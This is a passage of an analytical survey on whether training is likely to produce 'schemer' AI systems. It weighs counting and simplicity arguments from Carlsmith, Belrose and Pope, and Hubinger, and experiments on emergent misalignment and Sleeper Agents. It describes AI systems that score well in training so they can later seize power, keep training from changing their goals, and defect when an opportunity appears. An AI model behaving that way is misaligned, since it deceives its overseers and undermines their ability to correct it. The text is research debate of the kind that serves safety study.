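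These theorems and toy experiments concern linear classifiers and do not show how large the differences are in modern networks. The 2026 study of financial time series mentioned earlier suggests that these differences can matter. But when the signal is as weak as it was in that study, many functions predict about equally well, so the optimiser can most affect which one training selects.

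## Counting arguments about what a trained AI system will want

Some researchers worry that an AI system could behave well in training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting this is that far more of the systems that would score well in training have this motive than lack it. This is a claim about which of many fitting solutions training finds, so the evidence on volume and SGD is relevant, although it comes from experiments on much smaller networks. Critics say that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise.

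### Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* calls a system with this motive a schemer. A schemer's goal extends beyond the current episode, the stretch of activity that training rewards. It scores well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later to pursue that goal, for instance by keeping training from changing the goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "deceptive alignment" for a similar idea, in which a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal different from the one people want and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it.

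The argument assumes that the system has goals and understands how training works. Suppose engineers reward it for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of system that would score well:

| Kind of system | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode |
| Misgeneralised non-training-gamer | Something that nearly always goes with getting gold coins |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | The reward itself |
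| Schemer | Almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time |

The argument then has four steps:

1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to score well.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of goals, because nearly any long-term goal gives them a reason to score well.
3. So more of the possible systems that score well are schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, SGD will probably produce a schemer.

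Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step, which treats SGD as equally likely to select each individual system. He imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal that scores well. A uniform draw would then almost certainly produce a schemer. But if each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps could offset that ratio. A very large training run may have over a million steps.

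Those steps help only if something makes training favour non-schemers. If both kinds gave the same answers on every training example, their loss would be equal however long training lasted. Carlsmith thinks training might still favour non-schemers, because scheming takes extra reasoning that a system could put to better use.

He gives more weight to a looser version, the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so he thinks the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids them all. He describes this version as unprincipled and informal.

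### The same argument applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) parody the argument by applying it to overfitting. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new data. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning SGD should produce a network that overfits. In practice it usually produces one that generalises.

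Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. If all of these functions were equally likely, the network would have about a one in 10^185,000,000 chance of getting more than half of the other sums right. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise. They also say that wider networks can express more functions, most of them bad, but usually generalise better than narrow ones.

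The parody refutes counting arguments that give every function equal weight, an approach that also failed in Mingard and colleagues' experiments. But it does not rule out arguments that count parameter settings, because randomly drawn networks that fit their training data often perform well above chance on new data.

Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals needs a measure rather than a literal count, and that a real computer allows only finitely many parameter settings. A counting argument for scheming could therefore still hold despite the parody if schemers took up most of the parameter space that scores well, but nobody has shown that they do.

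### What ignorance justifies

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any. The probability of a schemer then depends on how we divide up the outcomes. It is 25% if we treat Carlsmith's four kinds of system as equally likely, 50% if we divide systems only into schemers and non-schemers, and close to 100% if we count individual goals.

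A later essay, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. We inscribe an equilateral triangle in a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random. It is 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Which answer applies depends on how we choose the chord.

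The essay still treats counts as some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they reflect how training works. It compares training to evolution. It suggests that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Evolution nevertheless produces legs easily. A commenter objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of dividing them up. The author replied that this is also a counting argument, applied to ways of dividing up the possibilities, and has the same weakness.

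Carlsmith defended the hazy version in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. Suppose Bob lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should give substantial probability to his having eaten Chinese food. Now suppose we learn he recently went golfing, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about where he ate. Similarly, the fact that SGD avoids overfitting shows that it is biased toward networks with some property, but not whether schemers have that property.

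The analogy understates the evidence against counting, because networks have generalised on many tasks where a count of functions would predict failure. If Bob's choices over hundreds of outings bore no relation to how many restaurants of each kind there were, we would stop using those numbers to predict his dinner. But we still would not know that he dislikes Chinese food. The parody therefore removes one reason to expect schemers but does not rule them out.

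Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. An estimate that low requires evidence that training disfavours scheming. They point out that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices an opportunity. However, the strength of this bias depends on the architecture, and language models already learn to give very different answers when a single word changes. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, in which long chains of reasoning would be hard to implement. This would make any system that reasons in many steps less likely to arise, including a capable one that does not scheme.

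### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who presented a version of the counting argument in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), agrees that counting functions is a mistake. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, he argued that one should count programs instead, weighting each by the probability of producing it by writing random bits, which is 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits.

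Suppose a program that generalises takes 100 bits, and one that memorises takes 200 bits plus another 1,000 to specify its answers to new inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ memorising programs, each with probability 2⁻¹²⁰⁰, so together they have probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. The single generalising program has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is 2¹⁰⁰ times as much. This way of counting correctly predicts generalisation.

Hubinger then applies it to goals. He assumes that aligned and deceptive systems have equally complex world models and planning procedures, so that only their goals differ. Let a be the number of bits that specify the aligned goal, l the number that make a goal long-term, and b the number that say which long-term goal it is. If any choice of those last b bits leads to deception, the probabilities are in the ratio

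P(deceptive) / P(aligned) = 2^(−l) / 2^(−a) = 2^(a − l)

With a = 50, l = 30 and b = 40, each deceptive goal takes 70 bits, so it is about a million times less likely than the aligned one. But there are 2⁴⁰ deceptive goals, and together they are about a million times more likely.

The calculation is valid and answers the parody, but its result depends on whether l is smaller than a, which nobody has measured. The 20-bit difference in the example is less than three characters of ordinary text, and switching to another programming language could easily reverse it. The calculation also includes only one acceptable alternative to deception. When another commenter pointed out that many other goals might track the reward closely without leading to deception, Hubinger agreed that the model leaves out this possibility.

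It is also unclear how program length relates to a network's weights. Belrose replied that she saw no reason why arguments about idealised computers should apply to neural networks. The analogy has some basis, since surplus neurons work much like unused bits. But the relevant quantity is then the number of weights a function constrains, and a short program can need many carefully set weights. Hubinger said he would happily count parameter settings instead, but that we do not understand parameter space well enough to do so effectively.

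### The simplicity argument

Another argument is that SGD may favour schemers if it favours simple solutions. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training can give it a very simple one. A non-schemer may need a more complicated goal, such as following instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could matter. A simpler goal could help a system score well, because it takes up fewer parameters and leaves more for the task. Or simplicity could be an inductive bias in the usual sense, an additional selection pressure that makes SGD more likely to find the simpler of two systems with equal scores.

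On the first reading, Carlsmith estimates that the advantage is tiny. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes no more than about a million. A schemer needs those concepts too, because it has to understand what its trainers want. Its advantage is therefore limited to the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, about 50 bits are enough to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, a schemer needs at most about 50 fewer parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

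On the second reading, 50 bits could matter a great deal. If each bit halves a solution's share of parameter space, 50 bits reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. But in the Bayesian posterior with a million training examples, a schemer would lose this whole advantage if its average loss were only 0.000035 higher. SGD might not make this trade-off in the same way, so the calculation shows only that the size of the advantage depends on which reading is correct.

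Scheming may also make the rest of the system more complex, since a schemer has to work out when to behave well and when to defect. If SGD strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, it might also produce a system that wants to maximise hydrogen, even though hydrogen had nothing to do with its training. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. One could reply that concepts which matter in training are easier to turn into goals, but that would also favour the goal that training rewards, and the reward itself.

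Belrose and Pope also parody this argument. In their parody, a network that overfits could output a constant on all new data, which is simpler than giving the right answers, so SGD should prefer to overfit. This parody is weaker than the first because, as Carlsmith replied, fitting the training data and then switching to an unrelated rule does not seem simple. In Hubinger's terms, such a program would have to store the training answers as well as the constant.

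A preference for simplicity can also cause trouble without scheming. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that human values involve many edge cases and subtle distinctions, so training may settle on a simpler pattern even when the data single out aligned behaviour as the best solution. Similarly, on a small scale, the networks that Shah and colleagues trained relied on a simple feature and ignored more reliable ones.

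### Simplicity as volume

Some people in this debate define a solution's simplicity by the size of its basin in parameter space. Memorising is then complex because it constrains more parameters and so has a smaller basin. This definition ties simplicity to something that could affect training, but one would then have to measure schemers' volume to show that they are simple, and could not rely on their goals seeming easy to describe. Carlsmith warns against using "simpler" to mean "more probable at the outset", because the preference for simplicity then becomes true by definition, as it does when volume defines simplicity.

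In *Many Arguments for AI x-Risk Are Wrong*, Alex Turner (2024) accepts that volume is a better basis for a counting argument than the number of functions. But he objects that estimating volume would require counting the ways a network could implement each behaviour, accounting for all the architecture's symmetries, and that nobody can yet do this for future systems. Supporters of singular learning theory say that it makes such volumes measurable, but their estimates describe the region around an already trained network, so comparing schemers with non-schemers would require an example of each. In many experiments, SGD also doesn't find solutions in proportion to their volume, so even exact volumes would not be enough to determine which system it produces.

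Turner argues only against expecting schemers from pretraining followed by light training on human feedback, and sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Carlsmith's estimate is for goal-directed systems trained on varied tasks with long time horizons. Both could therefore be right about the kind of training they discuss.

### From small networks to language models

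Most experiments on volume compare networks that fit every training example. Language models rarely fit all of theirs, because developers usually train them on most of their text only about once and no model can predict every next word. When a model is trained on each passage only once, its loss on that passage is already a test on new data, so memorising the passage helps little unless the text recurs. The choice between memorising and generalising, on which the parody depends, is therefore less central for language models. More of the uncertainty concerns situations unlike anything in training, such as a real opportunity to seize power.

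Developers then train the model further, often with rewards, starting from the pretrained weights, so the result is less like a random draw from the distribution of starting weights. Networks with a given goal could take up much of that distribution and still be far from the pretrained network. In the diagonal linear networks described earlier, the starting weights alone determined which fitting solution gradient flow reached. If later training behaves similarly, what the model learned from text may matter more than how many goals are possible.

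It is also unclear which parameter settings count as having a given goal. Mingard and colleagues could treat two networks as computing the same function if they agreed on 100 images, but a schemer and an honest system might agree on every test that anyone gives them. Belrose and Pope regard goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour, and reject the idea that a network has a separate "goal slot" whose contents could be changed without affecting its abilities. On this view, the region of parameter space for a goal would depend on what a network does in every situation it might meet.

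This dispute also matters to the parody. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain others. If goals explain behaviour, we could spread probability evenly over goals without doing the same for functions, and the two counting arguments would no longer be parallel. Belrose and Pope respond that behaviour is more fundamental than goals. Carlsmith answers that explicit goals do explain some behaviour, as when someone buys a flight because she wants to go to New York. If an AI system plans this way, we could try to define its goal in terms of its internal representations, but nobody has a test that identifies such a goal in an arbitrary network.

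Another difficulty is that the outcome of training may depend on the order in which a system learns things. Hubinger's talk treats the inductive biases of machine learning as poorly understood, so it considers two cases separately. If the outcome depends heavily on the path of training, a system might acquire a goal early, before it understood its training well enough to scheme. Counting and simplicity arguments apply to the other case, in which the outcome does not depend heavily on the path. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concludes that the route to deceptive alignment ranges from "very unlikely to plausible", depending on a model's inductive biases and how people use it.

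### Experiments on equally rewarded behaviours

Researchers can at least observe which behaviour training produces when the training data fit several. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Going right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin in a small percentage of training episodes corrected this. The rule the agent had learned was unintended but simple, although countless stranger rules would have earned the same reward.

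Training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. The model could fit the examples by giving bad answers only on that subject, so the data don't determine how it behaves on others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the original model could predict where the bad behaviour would spread. They trained models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, then tested them on 822 other prompts.

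For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the harmful training prompts. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the answer tended to be after training. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 for the original models. The relation is weaker for single prompts than these figures suggest, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best-performing layer. On three of the four data sets, more open-ended prompts also tended to be closer, which could explain part of the effect there.

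The form of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of conversation, the rate of misaligned answers was 52.5% lower on average. Counting the goals that fit the content would give the same result for both versions, so it could not predict this difference.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity before the narrow training predicted behaviour afterwards. They then varied the learning schedule to look for solutions that fitted one set of harmful examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong runs of this kind. Such solutions may have little volume or be hard to reach from the pretrained weights, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

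None of these experiments tests for scheming, because the researchers supplied the harmful behaviour and the models did not have to hide it. Hubinger points instead to *Sleeper Agents*, in which his group trained models to reason deceptively. That reasoning survived later safety training in large models but not in small ones. A critic replied that deception might respond differently to safety training if a model developed it for its own ends. *Sleeper Agents* shows that ordinary safety training does not always remove deceptive reasoning once it exists, but it does not show how likely training is to produce it.

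Even emergent misalignment may be less stable than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A forecast of how a model will generalise may therefore depend on details of the training data as minor as answer length.
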